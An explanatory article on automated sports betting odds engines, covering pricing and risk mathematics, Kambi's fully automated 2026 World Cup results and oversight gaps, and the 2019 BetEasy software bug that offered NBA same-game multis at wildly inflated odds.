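# Automated betting odds engines: how they fail and how people oversee and stop them

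## How an odds engine prices bets and limits losses

A bookmaker takes bets at prices it sets and pays winning customers out of its own funds. For each sporting event it opens several markets, each a single question customers can bet on, such as who wins the first quarter. An odds engine is the software that sets and updates the prices in those markets and controls the risk on them. To set a price, it starts with a forecast of how likely an outcome is. It also decides, much as an insurer does, how much money to take on each outcome, from which customers, and when to stop taking bets.

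People used to do all of this. An odds compiler studied form and set a price, a clerk entered each bet in a ledger, a trader read the ledger and adjusted the price, and a settler worked out the winnings afterwards. That was fast enough when bookmakers took bets only before the start, while the chances stayed fairly stable, as *Optimal Bookmaking* (Lorig, Zhou and Zou, 2019) describes. It was too slow for live betting, which means betting on a match during play. *Bettors' reaction to match dynamics* (Michels, Ötting and Langrock, 2022) cites industry figures for Europe showing that only 45% of betting volume is placed before kick-off. Every goal now forces new prices in many markets at once, and prices also change by smaller amounts between goals.

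### One bet from feed to settlement

Suppose a customer wants to bet £500 on Team A to beat Team B in a basketball match that can't end in a draw. The engine first takes in a feed, which is a stream of match data or ready-made odds from an outside supplier such as Sportradar, a Swiss company whose scouts follow matches and report on them. A bookmaker's own traders used to get this information by watching television or keeping a telephone line open to the ground.

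A probability model uses the data to estimate each side's chance of winning, say 60% for A and 40% for B, which was once the odds compiler's job. Software then converts each probability into decimal odds, the total returned per unit staked if the bet wins. The odds at which neither the bookmaker nor the bettor profits on average are one divided by the probability, or 1.67 for A and 2.50 for B. To make a profit, the bookmaker shortens both odds, which compilers once did by hand. Multiplying them by 0.96, for example, gives 1.60 and 2.40.

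Dividing one by the decimal odds converts them back into a probability, called the implied probability, which here is 62.5% for A and 41.7% for B. The two add up to 104.2%, and the bookmaker's profit comes from the excess over 100%. Bhatt, Ordentlich and Sabag (2025), in *Optimal Online Bookmaking for Binary Games*, call this sum the overround and write it Γ. If stakes arrive in proportion to the implied probabilities, the bookmaker keeps 1 − 1/Γ of the money whoever wins, which is 4% in this example. This expected share of stakes is the margin. The realised margin, which is the share the bookmaker actually kept over some period, can be quite different.

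The odds then go to the website and the app. *Odds Change*, a page of Sportradar's technical documentation, describes updates that carry the current odds for every outcome in the markets they cover and leave all other markets unchanged. The format also has an optional flag, now deprecated, for a price that someone changed by hand.

How much of the £500 the engine will accept depends on the customer. Shop managers who knew their regulars used to decide this. Sportradar's risk service gives each account a number, the Customer Confidence Factor (CCF), which reflects whether the customer's betting limit is regular, restricted or VIP. According to Sportradar's *FAQs*, the number is typically between 0.01 and 10.00. Risk analysts generally set it based on the account's betting activity and staking patterns, and Sportradar's *Automatic CCF Adjustments* describes a machine-learning model that suggests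 a value.

The next step is deciding whether to accept the bet. Clerks used to telephone head office about large bets. Sportradar's *Introduction* to its risk service describes an automated process in which the bookmaker sends the bet to Sportradar, whose software keeps a running total of the bookmaker's exposure on that match and market. The software recommends whether to accept or reject the bet, mostly within 25 milliseconds of starting the check. Sportradar's *Alternative Stake* describes an option for the reply to include the largest stake that would be allowed if the customer's stake exceeds a limit. If the odds have moved since the customer submitted the bet, the default setting in Sportradar's *Alternative Odds* is to reject it, though a bookmaker can choose to accept any change.

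Sportradar's *Bet Referral* lets a bookmaker's traders review and accept bets that the software would otherwise refuse on liability grounds. Because the review covers only refusals, traders are not shown a bet at a badly wrong price if the customer is within the limits.

Once the engine accepts the £500 bet, the bookmaker has a liability, which is the amount it must pay out if a given outcome happens. Three more customers then bet. After the third of these four bets, the engine shortens the odds on A to 1.50 and lengthens the odds on B to 2.65, and the fourth customer bets on B at the new odds.

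| Bet | Total staked | Liability if A wins | Liability if B wins | Result if A wins | Result if B wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £500 on A at 1.60 | £500 | £800 | £0 | −£300 | +£500 |
| £100 on B at 2.40 | £600 | £800 | £240 | −£200 | +£360 |
| £300 on A at 1.60 | £900 | £1,280 | £240 | −£380 | +£660 |
| £400 on B at 2.65 | £1,300 | £1,280 | £1,300 | +£20 | £0 |

Traders used to do the same calculations with a ledger. Some engines now adjust prices directly in response to incoming bets. Sportradar's *Introduction and Integration Details* describes one such service, Alpha Odds, which the company sells to bookmakers that share data on their incoming bets.

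The engine can suspend a market at any point, which closes it to new bets while the odds stay on display. Traders used to do this by shouting across the room or pressing a button. Sportradar's *Bet Stop* lists four conditions that must all hold before a bookmaker takes a bet: messages have arrived from Sportradar's system within the last 20 seconds, the product covering the match is not down, the market is active, and the chosen outcome is active. Sportradar sends a stop signal as soon as one of its operators detects an issue, often before giving a cause. The 20-second rule detects a feed that has stopped sending messages, but not one that keeps sending wrong numbers.

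The last step is settlement, when the engine matches the reported result to the bets and pays £1.60 for each £1 on A if A won. A settler used to do this by working through the betting slips. According to Sportradar's *Market Status*, a settled market can still reopen, for instance when officials review a goal and disallow it, and in rare error conditions it can end up cancelled.

### Balancing the book or backing an estimate

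The fourth bet in the table removed nearly all of the risk but lowered the bookmaker's expected profit. If A's true chance is 60%, the expected profit was £36 after three bets, which is 4% of the £900 staked. After the fourth it was £12, because 2.65 is more than the fair price of 2.50 for B. The bookmaker gave up £24 in expected profit to avoid a possible loss of £380.

Whether that is a good trade depends on what the bookmaker wants. Lorig and colleagues model the choice with a price *u* between 0 and 1 for a bet that pays one unit, so that *u* is simply one divided by the decimal odds. Bets on an outcome arrive at a rate λ, which falls as the price rises and rises with the outcome's probability *p*. For a bookmaker that cares only about expected wealth, they prove that the best prices at each moment are those that maximise the sum, over all outcomes, of

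λ(*p*, *u*) × (*u* − *p*).

This expression does not include the number of bets already on the book. An existing imbalance is a sunk cost, so the bookmaker should keep charging the mark-up that earns most from the next customer. If demand falls exponentially at a rate β as the mark-up grows, the best price is *p* + 1/β, regardless of how unbalanced the book is.

Risk aversion changes the result. In the model's example with three outcomes, at probabilities of one half, one third and one sixth, a risk-averse bookmaker raises the price of the first outcome as bets on it accumulate and cuts the prices of the other two. Traders have long balanced their books this way, and in the model it is the optimal policy. Both results assume that the bookmaker's probabilities are right and that it knows how demand responds to price. The model also leaves out rival bookmakers, which is a large omission when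 customers can compare odds in seconds.

Backing an estimate pays only when the customers are wrong in the right direction. Zhu, Soen and colleagues (2024), in *Online Learning in Betting Markets*, make this exact for a market with two outcomes and no margin. Each customer follows the Kelly rule, staking the amount that maximises the expected logarithm of their wealth. Write *g* for the bookmaker's estimate of A's chance, *m* for the customers' average belief and *a* for the price. The expected profit per unit of customer wealth is then

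(*a* − *g*)(*m* − *a*) / (*a*(1 − *a*)).

The bookmaker's expected profit is positive only when the price lies between its own estimate and the customers' average belief. With an estimate of 60%, an average belief of 70% and a price of 0.65, the bookmaker expects to earn about 1.1% of its customers' wealth. If the true chance is 75%, the same price loses 2.2% of that wealth on average, so the strategy's profit depends on the accuracy of the forecast. However, Zhu and colleagues show that a margin and widely scattered beliefs among customers can yield a profit even when the average customer agrees with the bookmaker.

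Balancing can in principle work with no forecast at all. Bhatt and colleagues imagine betting in *T* rounds. In each round the bookmaker posts odds on two outcomes, customers divide one unit of money between them in any way they like, and the bookmaker sees the bets before posting new odds. The overround Γ stays constant. The largest profit that the bookmaker can guarantee, whatever the customers do and whoever wins, is exactly

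*T* × (1 − (1 + 1/√*T*) / Γ).

This is positive whenever Γ exceeds 1 + 1/√*T*. At the 4% margin of the basketball example, the guarantee turns positive after 576 rounds. Over 2,500 rounds it reaches 52 units, compared with 100 units if the money had been perfectly balanced. Tal and Sabag (2025), in *Optimal Online Bookmaking for Any Number of Outcomes*, extend the result to markets with more than two outcomes. The excess overround still shrinks in proportion to 1/√*T*, but over many rounds it must be about 1.7 times as large with three outcomes as with two, and 2.3 times as large with four. Bookmakers charge more in markets with more outcomes. For British football, Tal and Sabag give overrounds below about 1.1 for two-outcome markets, around 1.15 for three outcomes and up to 1.6 for bets on the final score.

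The theorem holds even if every customer knows the winner in advance, but it depends largely on betting taking place in equal, fixed rounds. Real customers with good information bet heavily while the odds are too long and stop once the odds are right, so the later rounds in which the bookmaker would recover its losses never take place. Stake limits bring practice a little closer to the theory because they prevent one bet from outweighing all the others. Ordinary betting is also uneven. In 306 German Bundesliga matches, Michels and colleagues found that the home team's share of the stakes placed each minute averaged 49%, excluding bets on the draw, with a standard deviation of 31 percentage points.

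### Live football prices from two goal rates

Football shows how little a live-price model needs. Divos, del Bano Rollin and colleagues (2018), in *Risk-Neutral Pricing and Hedging of In-Play Football Bets*, treat the goals of the two teams as independent Poisson processes. Each team scores at a constant average rate, and a goal in one minute makes a goal in the next no more and no less likely. If a team's rate is λ and the time left is *s*, the chance that it scores exactly *n* more goals is

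e^(−λ*s*) × (λ*s*)^*n* / *n*!

The fair price of any bet on the final score follows by adding up the chances of all the scores that make it win.

Suppose that before kick-off the engine forecasts 2.7 goals in total, with the home team scoring 0.3 more than the away team. That means 1.5 goals for the home team and 1.2 for the away team. Sportradar's pre-match feed supplies the total and the difference as "expected totals" and "expected supremacy". The first hour is goalless, and then the home team scores. Just before that goal, a third of the match remained, so the engine forecast 0.5 more goals for the home team and 0.4 for the away team.

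| Outcome | Chance at 0–0 | Fair odds | Chance at 1–0 | Fair odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home win | 28.9% | 3.46 | 78.1% | 1.28 |
| Draw | 49.2% | 2.03 | 17.9% | 5.57 |
| Away win | 21.9% | 4.56 | 4.0% | 25.1 |

When the home team takes a one-goal lead, a shortcut for finding its new price is to add the chances of a home win and a draw from just before the goal, which gives 28.9% + 49.2% = 78.1%. This works because a team leading by one goal wins if it scores at least as many goals as its opponent in the remaining half hour. Prices also change between goals. Had the match stayed goalless for ten more minutes, the chance of a draw would have risen from 49% to 60%.

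Divos and colleagues fitted the two rates, minute by minute, to 31 different prices on Betfair, an exchange where customers bet against one another. Across ten matches of the 2012 European Championship, the model's prices differed from the market's by an average of 1.57 times the gap between buying and selling offers. That is a close fit for a model with two adjustable numbers. It shows that the formula can reproduce market prices, but not that those prices were right. The fitted rates also rose as matches went on, although the model assumes they stay constant.

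A bookmaker is most at risk just after a goal, when the chance of a home win has jumped but the engine's price has not. If the engine offered 3.30 on the home win, including its margin, a customer who bets at that price just after the home side scores has a 78% chance of collecting £3.30 for each £1 staked. Each £1 bet is then worth about £2.58 on average. Spectators at the ground see the goal before the data feed reports it, and some bet during that gap or pass the news to others who do, which the trade calls courtsiding. The Gambling Commission, the British regulator, explains in *In-play or in-running betting* that it does not regard courtsiding as the offence of cheating. Bookmakers protect themselves by suspending the market and by waiting briefly before accepting live bets.

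### Why the legs of one match do not multiply

A same-game multi, which American bookmakers call a same-game parlay, is one bet on several outcomes, called legs, in the same match. It pays only if every leg wins. When the legs are in unrelated matches, the chance of winning them all is the product of their separate chances. Within one match that product is usually wrong, because the same events affect several legs. For example, a home team might have a 50% chance of winning a football match, and its striker a 40% chance of scoring in it. The figures below are invented, but the pattern is typical.

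| | Striker scores | Striker does not score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home team wins | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| Home team does not win | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| Total | 40% | 60% | 100% |

Multiplying 50% by 40% gives 20%, or fair odds of 5.00. But the table shows a 30% chance of both happening, so the fair odds are 3.33. Even with a 4% margin taken off each leg's odds, multiplying them gives 4.61, and customers gain 38p on average for every £1 they stake. One leg can also make another less likely or even impossible. For example, "home win" and "no goals in the match" are both possible results, but they can't happen together.

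An engine can easily price a combination of bets that depend only on the score if it prices every leg from one grid of final scores, as the Poisson model does. It adds up the cells in which all the legs win. Combinations of players' statistics need another method. Watts (2026), in *Modeling the Joint Distribution of Box Score Statistics*, used a Gaussian copula, which describes each statistic separately and then links them through a table of correlations. He measured how a basketball player's points, rebounds and assists had moved together in earlier games, simulated 10,000 games and counted those in which the player cleared all three thresholds. Over about 22,000 performances by 207 players, multiplying the separate probabilities systematically understated how often the combinations occurred, with the largest errors at high thresholds. The copula did only slightly better than counting how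 often the player had cleared all three thresholds before, although counting doesn't help with a combination that has never happened. Watts did not test his estimates against bookmakers' odds.

Combinations are also hard to price because there are so many of them. Ten yes-or-no events have 1,024 joint outcomes. *ParlayMarket* (Rana, Nadkarni and colleagues, 2026) proposes storing one number for each event and one for each pair, 55 in all, and deriving every price from those, so that no two prices can contradict each other. On Kalshi, an American exchange for bets on events, dealers quote combinations on request, and the paper reports that some of these quotes made a combination more likely than its least likely leg, which is impossible. In the football table, that limit is 40%, and one line of code can check a quote against it.

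Bookmakers have good reason to offer these bets despite the difficulty. Watts cites an estimate by Whelan that bookmakers keep 19.2% of the money staked on parlays, and that customers lose about four times as much per dollar on them as on other bets.

### What suppliers call AI

Suppliers use the word "AI" loosely. Kambi (2026), which runs betting for other companies, reported that more than 60% of its first-quarter bets were "priced and traded by AI", and Sportradar's *Managed Trading Services* advertises "AI-driven calculation models". Either phrase could refer to a model trained on data or a rule written by an engineer. Sportradar's technical documentation is more specific, and an engine built from the components it describes uses both.

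| Step | Method |
|---|---|
| Live football price | A formula with a few numbers fitted to data, in models such as that of Divos and colleagues |
| Customer's limit | A learned model suggests a factor; analysts can also set it by hand |
| Delay on a live bet | A learned estimate, compared with a threshold the operator sets |
| Spotting customers who exploit late prices | A learned score between 0 and 1 |
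| Liability limit | Fixed rule |
| Odds that change while a customer is betting | Fixed setting, chosen by the bookmaker |
| Suspension | Fixed conditions, plus stop signals when a human operator detects an issue |

The delay on live bets combines a model with a configured threshold. The model in Sportradar's *Live Time Delay* uses the score, the minute, the market and the probability of the bet to estimate how much margin the bookmaker would lose if the odds changed or betting stopped just after the customer bet. The loss is acceptable if it falls below the threshold. Sportradar's separate *FAQs* describe a score for late betting, which rates whole accounts using signs such as unusual timing and sudden jumps in value.

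When a fixed rule fails, an engineer can read it, find the faulty line and show that the correction works. A learned model can give a poor answer in a situation unlike its training data, with no single faulty line to correct. Its mistakes also affect any fixed rule that uses its output. If the model's estimate of the loss is wrongly below the threshold, the rule will accept the bet every time, even though it is working as written.

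### Why wrong prices attract bets

Small pricing errors can lose a bookmaker money even when they average out, because customers can bet more where the odds are too long. Imagine ten markets, each on an even chance, with fair odds of 2.00. The engine should offer 1.92 in all of them but offers 2.20 in one and 1.64 in another, so the average is still 1.92. If customers bet at random and put £100 into each market, the bookmaker expects to keep £40 of the £1,000 staked, the intended 4%. If they instead put £500 on the 2.20 bet, nothing on the 1.64 bet and £100 on each of the other eight, the bookmaker takes £1,300 and expects to pay out £1,318.

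Customers can find mispriced odds by comparing bookmakers, even without a better forecast than the bookmakers have. Kaunitz, Zhong and Kreiner (2017), in *Beating the bookies with their own numbers*, collected closing odds from 32 bookmakers on 479,440 football matches and found that the average odds predicted results very accurately. So they used the average as their forecast and looked for bookmakers offering much higher odds. If the average odds on a team were 2.00, they would bet on it wherever a bookmaker offered more than 2.22. Over ten years of historical odds, 56,435 simulated bets of this kind returned a profit of 3.5%, while random bets at the best available odds lost 3.3%. They then bet real money for five months, also at a profit, until bookmakers restricted their accounts and they had to stop.

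Some of those generous odds were deliberate. Kaunitz and colleagues point out that bookmakers lengthen odds to win customers or to balance the book, as the engine did with B at 2.65. An outsider comparing prices can't tell odds lengthened on purpose from a fault.

A larger pricing error costs the bookmaker more on each bet and also attracts more bets. In one of the demand curves that Lorig and colleagues consider, bets on an even chance arrive three times as fast at odds of 4.00 as at the fair odds of 2.00, and nine times as fast at 10.00. They chose the curve for its sensible shape and did not fit it to data. If each winning bet returns one unit and one bet arrives per minute at the fair odds, the expected loss is 0.75 units a minute at 4.00 and 3.6 units a minute at 10.00. Many bookmakers' terms contain an obvious error rule, which lets them cancel or reprice bets taken at plainly wrong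 odds, but somebody first has to notice the error. Until then, a stake limit caps what each customer can take, but the total loss keeps growing for as long as the market stays open.

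## Kambi's World Cup of 2026, priced and settled without manual intervention

In June and July 2026, Kambi ran the betting on all 104 matches of the men's football World Cup through its odds engine, for dozens of bookmakers. Kambi wrote in its *Q2 Report 2026*, published that July, that the engine had priced, managed and settled the markets "end-to-end without manual intervention". Kambi had never run a major tournament this way. Nearly everything known about how it went comes from Kambi, which sells the engine.

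### The supplier, its engine and its traders

Kambi's main product, Turnkey Sportsbook, provides bookmakers with the whole process from odds to settlement. Another product, Odds Feed+, supplies only the odds, to bookmakers that run their own software. On an April 2026 earnings call, transcribed in Kambi's *Q1 2026* (2026), chief executive Werner Becher said the network had around 70 partners and handled about €17bn of bets a year.

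The bookmakers carry the liability for the bets. Kambi charges them fees and a commission on what they win from customers, after tax and some marketing costs. If the bookmakers took €17bn in bets in 2025 at that year's average margin of 10.8%, they kept about €1.8bn, and Kambi's revenue of €162m was roughly 9% of that. So when the engine takes bets at wrong odds, most of the loss falls on the bookmakers, unless their contracts shift it back to Kambi.

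Kambi has used the engine since 2022. According to Legal Sports Report's *Kambi Eyes AI Trading At World Cup After Mixed Earnings*, Becher said the engine fully handled 49% of the network's bets in 2025 and passed 50% in January 2026. The share was above 60% by the April call and about three quarters in the second quarter. By then the engine covered all football and a large part of the tennis at Roland Garros and Wimbledon. Kambi had also finished testing it on basketball and ice hockey and was waiting for the new seasons to start. These percentages count bets regardless of size, so they don't measure how much of the money at risk the engine controlled.

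Becher also said in April that Kambi still had around 300 traders among its roughly 1,000 staff, but he didn't describe their work. Many presumably priced the sports that the engine had not yet taken over, since nearly 40% of bets still fell outside it. Kambi doesn't say in its report whether any of them watched the World Cup markets with the power to suspend one, though this matters more for safety. "Without manual intervention" could mean that traders watched the markets and never needed to act, or that nobody was watching.

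People also work at the companies that supply betting data. Kambi spent €19.6m on data suppliers in 2025, and a supplier such as Sportradar has its own scouts and operators. Kambi's statement covers only its own handling of the markets, so it doesn't show how much human work went into the data.

### How far luck moves the margin

During the tournament, bookmakers using Turnkey Sportsbook took more than 100 million bets worth more than €1bn, an average of about €10 a bet and €9.6m a match. Their realised margin, which Kambi calls the operator trading margin, was 18%, so they kept about €180m. That is about €70m more than they would have kept at the 11% margin Kambi expects in a normal year.

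Kambi attributes much of the movement in its margin to sporting results. The table draws on Kambi's call on the third quarter of 2025, its *Q4 Report 2025* (2026) and the two 2026 documents above.

| Period | Realised margin | Kambi's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2025 | 10.3% | Strong July and August, then a sharp fall in September when results favoured customers |
| Fourth quarter 2025 | 11.2% | Mainly American football results that favoured bookmakers |
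| First quarter 2026 | 11.6% | Particularly strong margins in football and college basketball |
| Second quarter 2026 | 14.0% | Partly favourable results in the Champions League and the first half of the World Cup, helped by same-game multis |

A simple example shows where such swings come from. Suppose the favourite has a 60% chance of winning and the engine builds an 11% margin into both prices, offering 1.48 on the favourite and 2.23 against it. Customers put 75% of their money on the favourite. If it wins, the bookmaker loses 11% of the stakes. If it doesn't, the bookmaker keeps 44%. The bookmaker's average margin is still 11%, but the standard deviation is 27 percentage points. With 80% of the money on the favourite, the standard deviation rises to 36 points.

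For the World Cup, assume a standard deviation of 30 points per match, equal stakes on every match and results that are independent of one another. The standard deviation of the tournament's margin is then

30 / √104 = 2.9 percentage points.

If the expected margin is 11%, about two thirds of such tournaments would end with a margin between 8% and 14%, and 19 in 20 between 5% and 17%. A little under 1% would end at 18% or more. These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. Stakes are never equal across matches, and if 20 of the matches drew half the money, luck would affect the margin as much as it would over 65 matches with equal stakes. The expected margin for a World Cup may also be higher than Kambi's yearly figure.

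| Standard deviation per match | Stakes | Standard deviation for the tournament | Chance of 18% or more, if 11% is expected | Chance of 18% or more, if 14% is expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | Equal | 2.0 points | 0.02% | 2% |
| 30 points | Equal | 2.9 points | 0.9% | 9% |
| 30 points | Half on 20 matches | 3.7 points | 3% | 14% |
| 40 points | Half on 20 matches | 5.0 points | 8% | 21% |

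There is good reason to expect a margin above 11%, because customers bet more on high-margin same-game multis, which made up 22% of live bets at this World Cup, against 3% in 2022. Whelan estimates margins of 19.2% on combinations and about a quarter of that on other bets. At those rates, combinations would have to make up 43% of the money staked to produce an overall margin of 11%, 64% to produce 14%, and 92% to produce 18%. The change in what customers bet on could explain a few of the seven extra points but hardly all of them, and luck probably explains much of the rest. Kambi says its customers' spread across continents also helped by distributing the risk.

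Better pricing may have contributed too. Becher credits the engine with higher margins, and the yearly figure did rise from 10.0% in 2024 to 10.8% in 2025 as automation spread. In its report for 2025, though, Kambi links the improvement to customers' growing use of same-game multis. An automated engine makes those bets easier to offer, so it may have helped indirectly, but this doesn't show that its odds were more accurate than a trader's. In Kambi's favour, it had announced in February that the World Cup would be fully automated, so it did not choose the tournament for its good result. Yet after the tournament, Kambi left its margin forecast for the rest of 2026 at around 11%, so its management evidently didn't expect margins to stay near 18%.

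Even a normal margin would be weak evidence against pricing errors. On €1bn of stakes, a fault that cost bookmakers €1m would lower the margin by 0.1 points, while luck moves it by 2.9 points, or €29m, in an ordinary tournament. Even a €10m fault would be too small to distinguish from luck. If poor odds permanently lowered the expected margin by one point, a bookmaker would need 3,600 matches of equal size, or nearly 35 World Cups, for the drop to equal two standard deviations of luck.

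Results elsewhere in the industry moved the other way soon afterwards. *Super Group Lowers Revenue Guidance as Sports Results Bite* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that the betting company cut its revenue forecast for the year after poor sports results, although its third-quarter revenue had grown by 10%. To separate out this effect, the Italian bookmaker Lottomatica also calculates its profit at a "normalised payout", meaning what it would have earned had customers won at the usual rate. *Lottomatica Q3 Adjusted EBITDA Up 3% To €200 Million* (Mullan, 2026) reports that the company's adjusted third-quarter profit rose 17% on that basis and 3% at the actual payout.

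### What Kambi measured and what it did not publish

The Q2 report is much more detailed about sales than about errors.

| Subject | What the report contains |
|---|---|
| Volume | More than 100 million bets and €1bn staked |
| Profit | An 18% realised margin |
| Availability | A high ranking from an outside firm, without percentages |
| Rejected bets | A "sizeable reduction", without a number |
| Pricing errors | No figure |
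| Human interventions | A statement that there were none, without a count of alerts, overrides or stops |
| Cancelled or repriced bets | No figure |

The outside firm is Bettormetrics, a betting analytics company that Kambi describes as independent. It ranked Kambi's uptime during the World Cup, meaning the share of time that markets were open to bets, among the best in the industry. Becher described an earlier Bettormetrics comparison on the April call, covering the first 50 games of March Madness, the American college basketball tournament. It found that Hard Rock and BetRivers, which both use Kambi's odds, had the best uptime among major American bookmakers. Kambi does not report the scores or who paid for the research.

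These rankings are the best outside evidence about the tournament, because an observer can check from a bookmaker's website whether a market is open. But uptime doesn't measure whether the odds are right. A market offering odds of 10.00 on an even chance adds to uptime until somebody closes it. An outsider would need to compare the odds with prices elsewhere at the same moment and with what happened in the matches to learn whether they were right, and would need the bookmakers' records to learn how often bookmakers invoked their obvious error rules.

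Zero interventions would be impressive if traders had reviewed a sample of prices and found nothing to correct, but without such a review, zero would be expected however many errors the engine made.

Kambi's third-quarter results, published on 4 November 2026, covered the last 26 matches of the World Cup. Kambi attributed its "positive trajectory" partly to robust finances and new partners. Revenue rose 23% to €46.0m, but the new full-year profit forecast of around €26m implies a weaker fourth quarter (Tupikova, 2026, *Kambi Narrows Guidance as Brazil Ban and LeoVegas Moves Hit Q4*). Revenue is even less useful than the margin as a test of the odds, because it also reflects fees, taxes and the number of bookmakers under contract. For instance, LeoVegas is moving from Kambi's full service to buying odds alone, which lowers Kambi's revenue even if every price is right.

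### The outage of April 2026

Two months before the World Cup, Kambi's whole platform went down. Becher told investors that human error during an internal change to the network configuration had disrupted traffic between the company's data centres. He said that neither Kambi's software nor heavy load had caused the outage, and that staff had found the mistake quickly and fixed it permanently. He didn't say how long the outage lasted.

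The mistake happened on a Friday, at around 4 or 5 a.m. in what Becher called the Americas time zone. He took some comfort in the hour and said it was very early morning in Europe as well, but 4 a.m. in New York is 10 a.m. in Malta. Friday morning is still a quiet time for sport in both places, and the same mistake during a World Cup match would have stopped much more betting.

Becher defended the platform's record by citing 99.9% availability over the previous 12 months, which amounts to about 8.8 hours of downtime. If he rounded to the nearest tenth of a percent, the downtime could be from about 4.4 to 13.1 hours. Kambi could be down for four full World Cup matches in a year and still report 99.9%. The percentage counts every hour equally, though bookmakers take very little money in some hours and millions in others.

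This availability also differs from the uptime that Bettormetrics measures. Kambi's platform can be running normally while the engine has suspended half the markets in a match, with or without good reason.

On the April call, Becher said the outage could lead to compensation under agreements that guarantee bookmakers a certain level of service, but he didn't expect the amount to be material. In July, Kambi reported that "credits related to operational issues in April" had held back second-quarter revenue, which still grew by 13.5%. It didn't disclose the amount of the credits or break them down, but the outage most likely caused at least some of them.

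This was a fairly safe way to fail. Bookmakers lost sales while the platform was down, but they didn't take bets at wrong odds or build up liabilities they didn't know about. Everyone could also see that something had broken, whereas a wrong price can easily go unnoticed.

### Many bookmakers on one engine

The outage shows how one changed setting at a supplier can affect dozens of companies at once, whereas a bookmaker that builds its own engine can break only its own service. In some places, Kambi's partners make up most of the market. Becher said in April that Kambi supplies around 70% of the market in Colombia, and that its planned launches would take it into nine of Canada's ten provinces.

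Sharing an engine doesn't necessarily raise the average loss. Suppose 70 bookmakers each have their own engine, each engine makes a serious pricing error in one match in 1,000, and each error costs €10,000. Together the bookmakers lose an average of €700 per match, mostly through separate losses of €10,000. If they all share one engine with the same error rate, the average is still €700, but they all lose money on the same match, for a total of €700,000 about once in 1,000 matches. A specialist supplier can spend more on testing than a small bookmaker. If that halves the error rate, the average loss falls to €350 per match, and the bookmakers still lose €700,000 when an error occurs, but only about once in 2,000 matches.

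A wrong price is also easier to exploit when many bookmakers offer it. Stake limits apply to a customer's account at one bookmaker, so someone with accounts at ten bookmakers may be able to bet ten times as much, unless the supplier recognises the customer across the network.

Comparing odds with the market average, as Kaunitz and colleagues did, also becomes a weaker check. If 20 of 32 bookmakers share an engine that wrongly offers 4.00 on an even chance, and the other 12 correctly offer 2.00, the average is 3.25. The correct prices are further from that average than the wrong ones, so they look like the mistake. A bookmaker checking its odds against the market needs to know which rivals buy from the same supplier and leave them out.

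Becher argues for sharing an engine because every partner's bets help train it to price the next match better. A supplier that sees all the bets can also notice a rush of money on one outcome before any single bookmaker would, and can then correct the price for every bookmaker at once. Both of these advantages depend on a person or program watching for the rush. Becher estimates that about 30% of global betting runs on outsourced platforms, but even bookmakers with their own software now buy odds for particular sports. In 2023 DraftKings, a large American bookmaker, took bets for 13 minutes at wrong odds from a supplier.

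### The price of suspending a market

On the April call, Becher named more uptime, shorter suspensions and fewer refused bets among the main benefits of automation. If 55% of the average World Cup match's €9.6m in bets arrived during play, in line with the industry figures that Michels and colleagues cite, Kambi's bookmakers took about €53,000 in bets per minute of play. At an 11% margin, each minute with every market closed cost them roughly €5,800 in expected profit, less the profit on any bets that customers placed later instead.

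The cost of staying open with an out-of-date price is much higher. In the earlier football example, a bookmaker still offering 3.30 just after the home team's goal loses €1.58 on average for every €1 staked, compared with a normal expected profit of 11 cents. Let *q* be the chance that the price is out of date in this way. If the amount staked is the same either way, closing the market is the better choice whenever

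1.58 × *q* > 0.11 × (1 − *q*),

which means whenever *q* is above 6.5%. Out-of-date prices also attract customers who know about the goal. If they bring in three times as much money, the threshold falls to 2.3%. An engine should therefore suspend on weak evidence, and most of its suspensions will turn out to have been unnecessary. A bookmaker that suspends too often can lose customers to rivals for good, which raises the threshold somewhat, though this simple calculation leaves that out.

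Commercial pressure works against that caution. Suppliers score better in Bettormetrics' rankings the longer they keep markets open, and Becher presented the March Madness ranking to investors as proof of quality. Kambi would lose some commission if its partners paid out on bad prices, but the partners would bear most of the cost. Bookmakers comparing suppliers can look up whose markets stayed open longest, but they have no such ranking for bets taken at wrong odds.

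High uptime can still be a good sign, because an engine that reprices a match in two seconds after a goal can safely reopen its markets sooner than a trader who needs 30. But an engine that is slow to detect the goal will also have high uptime, because it closes its markets late. Bookmakers could tell the two apart by checking the bets accepted in the last few seconds before each suspension. If customers win those bets far more often than the odds imply, the engine is closing its markets too late.

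## BetEasy in 2019, a software update that priced the wrong bet

On 6 December 2019 the Australian bookmaker BetEasy released a software update to improve the performance of its same-game multis. The update caused BetEasy to offer some NBA basketball multis at odds up to 297 times too high. BetEasy noticed two days later, left the markets open for almost five more hours, and then cancelled the bets. Five customers with about A$340,000 in winnings at stake complained to the regulator in the Northern Territory, where BetEasy was licensed. The Northern Territory Racing Commission's *Reasons for Decision* (2022) describes the fault, the bets and the arguments in unusual detail, though the technical account comes from BetEasy.

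### How a first-quarter leg became a full-match leg

BetEasy bought these prices from SportCast. GGB News' *Scientific Games Acquires SportCast* credits the company with the original bet builder, and WCPO reports that it also supplied the odds behind DraftKings' 2023 error. Each request to SportCast included a number for the period of play: 0 for the whole match, 1 for the first half, 6 for the first quarter. The update rewrote the code that built these requests, and a bug in the new code set the period to 0 for any leg on a quarter or half line.

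A line is a handicap in points. "Memphis +2.5 in the first quarter" wins unless Memphis trails by three or more points at the end of the quarter. One customer combined that leg with "Utah −11.5" over the whole match, which wins if Utah wins by at least 12. The two legs can easily both win if Memphis starts well and then fades, as it did in this match. Land of Basketball's *Game Stats* shows Memphis leading 36–32 after the first quarter and Utah winning 126–112.

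SportCast received a request for a different bet, which required Utah to win by at least 12 points and also by no more than two. That is impossible, so the engine should not have quoted a price. It quoted odds of 1,506.02, when the correct odds for the customer's actual bet were 5.07. The complainants' other winning bets also became impossible in this way when the engine misread them.

| Legs | Favourite's winning margin, as misread | Correct odds | Odds offered | Times too high |
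|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memphis +2.5 in first quarter; Utah −11.5 | At most 2 and at least 12 | 5.07 | 1,506.02 | 297 |
| Memphis +3.5 in first quarter and to win it; Utah −7.5 and to win | At most 3 and at least 8 | 8.40 | 757.58, later 506.07 | 90, later 60 |
| Cleveland +0.5 in first quarter and to win it; Orlando −3.5 and to win | At most 0 and at least 4 | 7.96 | 131.76 | 17 |
| Charlotte +0.5 in first quarter and to win it; Brooklyn −2.5 and to win | At most 0 and at least 3 | 6.72 | 78.58 | 12 |

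The Commission reports that the odds were "up to 150 times greater" than they should have been, but in the first row, which uses prices from the Commission's own list, they were 297 times greater.

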